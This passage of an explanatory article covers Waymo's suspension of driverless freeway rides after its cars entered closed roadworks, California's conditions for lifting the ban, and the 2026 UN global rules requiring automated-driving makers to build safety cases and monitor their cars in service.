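According to KJZZ, Waymo had already sent out new software by November 23 and was continuing freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel. Before lifting the ban, California wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, welcomed the ban and said it was firmer than regulators' previous actions.

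### Global rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for cars that do all the driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The European Union, China, Japan and the United States were among those that endorsed them (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*). The forum also amended about 90 older regulations, partly to cover cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

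The rules come in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test its cars virtually, on tracks and on roads, and document why they are safe. This resembles how nuclear plant designs must be justified, and it means the company has to show that its cars are safe rather than rely on an assumption about how fast a driver reacts.

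The maker must also monitor its cars and report on them after they enter service. Waymo's experience suggests that this may be the most important requirement. The company recalled its cars, changed the software and returned to the freeway, but four months later its cars again entered closed roadworks. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, similarly describes the rules as the start of a changing framework, not as proof that the technology works.
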